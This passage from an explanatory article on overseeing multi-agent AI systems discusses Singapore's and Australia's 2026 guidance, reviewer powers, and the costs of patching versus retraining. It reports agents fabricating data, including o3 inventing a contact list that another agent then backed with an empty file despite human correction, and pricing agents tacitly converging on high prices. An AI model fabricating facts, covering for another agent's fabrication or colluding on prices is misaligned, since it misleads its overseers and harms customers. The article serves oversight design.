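The document company runs every agent in its chain. But if a customer starts using an agent to read and answer the letters, the network will contain an agent that the company can't inspect or repair.

Organisations also need to divide authority internally. IMDA describes how the accounting and consulting firm PwC Singapore did this for three agents that draft parts of internal reports. A named owner is accountable for how staff use the system, and a risk team advises on controls. The engineers who built the system also change its instructions and watch for changes in the underlying model. The staff who use the drafts check and approve them but don't manage updates.

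The document company could let any office stop its own letters but let only the extractor's team change the extractor. If an office stops its letters by mistake, it can end the delay itself, but a mistaken change to the extractor could spread to all 40 offices. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving reviewers the power to stop an agent or roll back its actions, because a reviewer who can only approve requests cannot intervene.

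A company that rents its model probably can't retrain it. It can add rules and correctors and ask the developer for a lasting repair, though it may still have to answer for errors in the meantime. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees important gaps in legal liability, especially for model developers. If Rossini is right, the developer may have less legal reason than the company to repair the shared cause, even though the developer is best placed to do it.

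### Official guidance from 2026

Singapore launched its framework in January 2026 and published an expanded version in May. The report by Reid and colleagues followed in August. They work at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote it for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It sets out options without prescribing any, and it does not commit the Australian government to a policy. Neither document sorts its advice into local and central, but most of it fits one or the other:

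| | Local checks | Central oversight |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore (IMDA)** | Give each agent only the tools it needs, make agents exchange structured messages, and require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Issue and track all agents' identities and permissions in one system, log their actions, monitor for unusual behaviour, and review changes that could affect other agents |
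| **Australia (Reid and colleagues)** | Use a fixed format at each handoff, check intermediate results, and confirm an agent's authority before each sensitive action | Compare the final result with the original task, record the whole run, and give reviewers the power to stop it. When several organisations take part, monitor all their agents together |

Both documents recommend structured messages, and Reid and colleagues rank them among the most valuable technical investments for a company that runs all its own agents. In their example, a contractor asks an office assistant for a trip to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes the request on in ordinary prose, without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to fill in a form, the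 booking agent would see the empty fields and ask about them, without needing a central overseer.

Every agent can do its own part correctly while the team still does the wrong job, and a form can't reveal this. To catch it, Reid and colleagues also recommend checking the final result against the user's original request. In the document chain, this check would need the invoice as well as the letter.

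Both documents also warn that people can't review everything agents do. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and pausing less important agents when requests exceed it. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action, since a low rate may mean they approve everything without checking. It may also mean the agent is usually right. Planting known errors among the requests, as Reid and colleagues propose, is a better test because the company knows which errors the reviewers should have caught.

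### What each repair costs over 180 days

The procedure identifies which repairs are possible, but the company may still have to choose between a patch and retraining. To compare them using invented figures, suppose one type of misreading affects 0.1% of the company's 40,000 daily tasks, and each error costs $50 in staff time and late payments. That makes 40 errors and a loss of $2,000 a day.

The company can build a corrector and copy it to all 40 extractors. This local patch takes one day and costs $1,000. It removes 80% of the errors, but its false alarms cost $160 a day. Retraining the shared model takes 30 days and costs $60,000. It removes 95% of the errors, but update regressions cost $200 a day. The company can also use the patch until the retrained model is ready.

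With the patch, the daily loss falls from $2,000 to $560, made up of $400 from the remaining errors and $160 from false alarms. After retraining, it is $300, made up of $100 from the remaining errors and $200 from regressions. Over 180 days, the totals are:

| Choice | Cost of the repair | Losses until the last repair is ready | Losses afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | $0 | $360,000 | – | $360,000 |
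| Patch only | $1,000 | $2,000 | 179 × $560 = $100,240 | $103,240 |
| Retraining only | $60,000 | 30 × $2,000 = $60,000 | 150 × $300 = $45,000 | $165,000 |
| Patch, then retraining | $61,000 | $2,000 + 29 × $560 = $18,240 | 150 × $300 = $45,000 | $124,240 |

The patch alone is cheapest. Adding the patch to a plan to retrain also makes sense, because it saves $40,760 during the wait.

Patching first and then retraining becomes the cheapest choice if the company keeps the system for more than about 261 days. Retraining costs $60,000. From day 30, it saves $260 a day compared with the patch alone, so it takes another 231 days to recover that cost.

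That changes if one retraining can fix several types of error. If there are ten types like this one, each with its own patch, the patched network loses $5,600 a day. If retraining still costs $60,000 and causes $200 a day of regressions in total, the daily loss afterwards is $1,200. The company then saves $4,400 a day and recovers the cost of retraining in about 14 days, which makes patches followed by retraining the cheapest option from about day 44. Over 180 days, this option costs $432,400, compared with $1,032,400 for patches alone.

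Fixing ten types of error may cause more regressions than fixing one, but even if regressions cost ten times as much, the break-even point moves only to about day 53. Most of the benefit comes from sharing the $60,000 across the types of error. Two types of error are enough for retraining to pay off within the 180 days, at about day 113.

### Changing the assumptions

The result for a single type of error depends heavily on false alarms. If each one costs $4 for staff to check, $160 a day covers 40 false alarms, or about 0.1% of the correct tasks. At 0.2%, false alarms cost $320 a day, and the patch followed by retraining becomes slightly cheaper over 180 days than the patch alone ($128,880 versus $131,880). At 1%, they cost about $1,600 a day, which cancels out the patch's savings. A corrector that rejected 7% of correct answers, the limit in the earlier example of a guarantee, would cost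 over $11,000 a day, far more than the original errors.

The loss per error matters just as much. The table holds all other figures constant, including the losses from false alarms and regressions.

| Loss per error | No repair | Patch only | Retraining only | Patch, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | **$36,000** | $37,000 | $97,500 | $98,500 |
| $50 | $360,000 | **$103,240** | $165,000 | $124,240 |
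| $500 | $3,600,000 | $765,640 | $840,000 | **$381,640** |

If each error costs less than about $5, the company should leave the fault uncorrected. If each error costs more than about $73, it should patch and then retrain, even for a single type of error.

The most serious omission is rare but severe errors, because an average can hide them. Suppose one misreading in 100,000 leads to a lawsuit that costs $5 million. That adds $50 to the average loss per error, doubling it to $100, and makes the patch followed by retraining cheaper than the patch alone, at $152,840 compared with $176,840. But the company would probably not learn this from its own records. Without a repair, it would make 7,200 errors in 180 days, with a 93% chance that none of them led to a lawsuit. In that case, the average loss in its records would still be $50.

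In the average, one loss of $5 million also counts the same as 100,000 losses of $50, although only the large loss might bankrupt the company. So the company should set separate limits for severe errors, for example by having a person approve every demand above $10,000, regardless of the cost model's result.

The model also assumes that the company notices the error on the first day and that each repair works as planned. A failed retraining would waste the $60,000, which is another reason to stay with the patch when there is only one type of error. With ten types, retraining could save $660,000 in daily losses over the 180 days, so it would be worth trying even with a 10% chance of success, provided that the company tested the new version and did not release a bad one.

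This comparison leaves out several other drawbacks and benefits. Patches can interfere with one another or become part of a correction cascade, and central oversight adds work to every task. However, a retrained model may also be able to read number formats that nobody has complained about yet.

### A false figure in one chain

IMDA mentions a supply chain in which an agent invents a stock figure, causing later agents to order too much or too little. Suppose a stock agent reports 40 units when the warehouse has 400, and a purchasing agent prepares an order for 360 more.

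The company can cancel the order until the supplier ships the goods, so it first puts the order on hold. Anyone who compares the figure with the warehouse database can see the error, so a check at this one handoff is enough. If the company corrects the figure, reruns the chain and gets the right order, it has found the cause. It then replays the same request through other copies of the stock agent. If they all look up the true figure, and the faulty agent has lost its access to the database, only that agent needs repair. Retraining would cost a lot and would not restore the access.

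The company also has to remove the false figure from any record that other agents use. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Correcting o3 would not have been enough while the file was still there.

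### A misreading shared by every copy

Suppose German invoices now arrive in all 40 offices, and every extractor misreads them. The company can't take back a letter once it is sent, so it holds letters whose amounts differ greatly from the purchase order. It adds the German number rule the same day, because each day of waiting costs $2,000.

That local check finds each error, and a central count shows that every office has the same one. Correcting the extractor fixes the letter, which shows that the extractor caused the error. The company tests the rule and sends the same version to every office.

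Whether to retrain depends on what other errors the extractors make. If this is the only one, keeping the rule is the better choice under the cost model for about the first 261 days. If the log shows that the extractors also misread Swiss apostrophes, and those errors cost about as much, the company should start preparing a retrained model and use a rule for each format in the meantime.

### A pattern that no single component reveals

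Reid and colleagues give the example of several sellers in an online marketplace, each with an agent that sets prices. The marketplace forbids price fixing, and the agents never discuss prices. But each agent learns that its rivals match any price cut and often follow a price rise, so prices settle well above the competitive level.

There is evidence for this pattern from live markets. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that had no explicit way to communicate. Language-model agents have converged on high prices in simulations, but there is no evidence yet that they do so in live markets.

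A check on one seller's pricing agent is unlikely to find the problem, because each price is a reasonable response to the others. There may also be no decisive error to trace. If one seller repaired its agent, the others could carry on as before, and sellers have little reason to make repairs because they all profit. Retraining a single model might not help when the sellers use different ones.

The marketplace's operator can see all the prices and has authority over everyone who sells there. It can look for prices that repeatedly rise together and suspend the agents involved while it investigates. It has to allow for innocent explanations. For example, petrol prices rise together when oil becomes more expensive. Suspending agents stops further harm but does not repay customers, so the operator needs to act early.

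If the same agents traded on the open internet, no operator could see all their prices or suspend them all. A seller could still monitor its own agent, but finding and stopping the pattern would probably require a public authority that could demand records from all the sellers.
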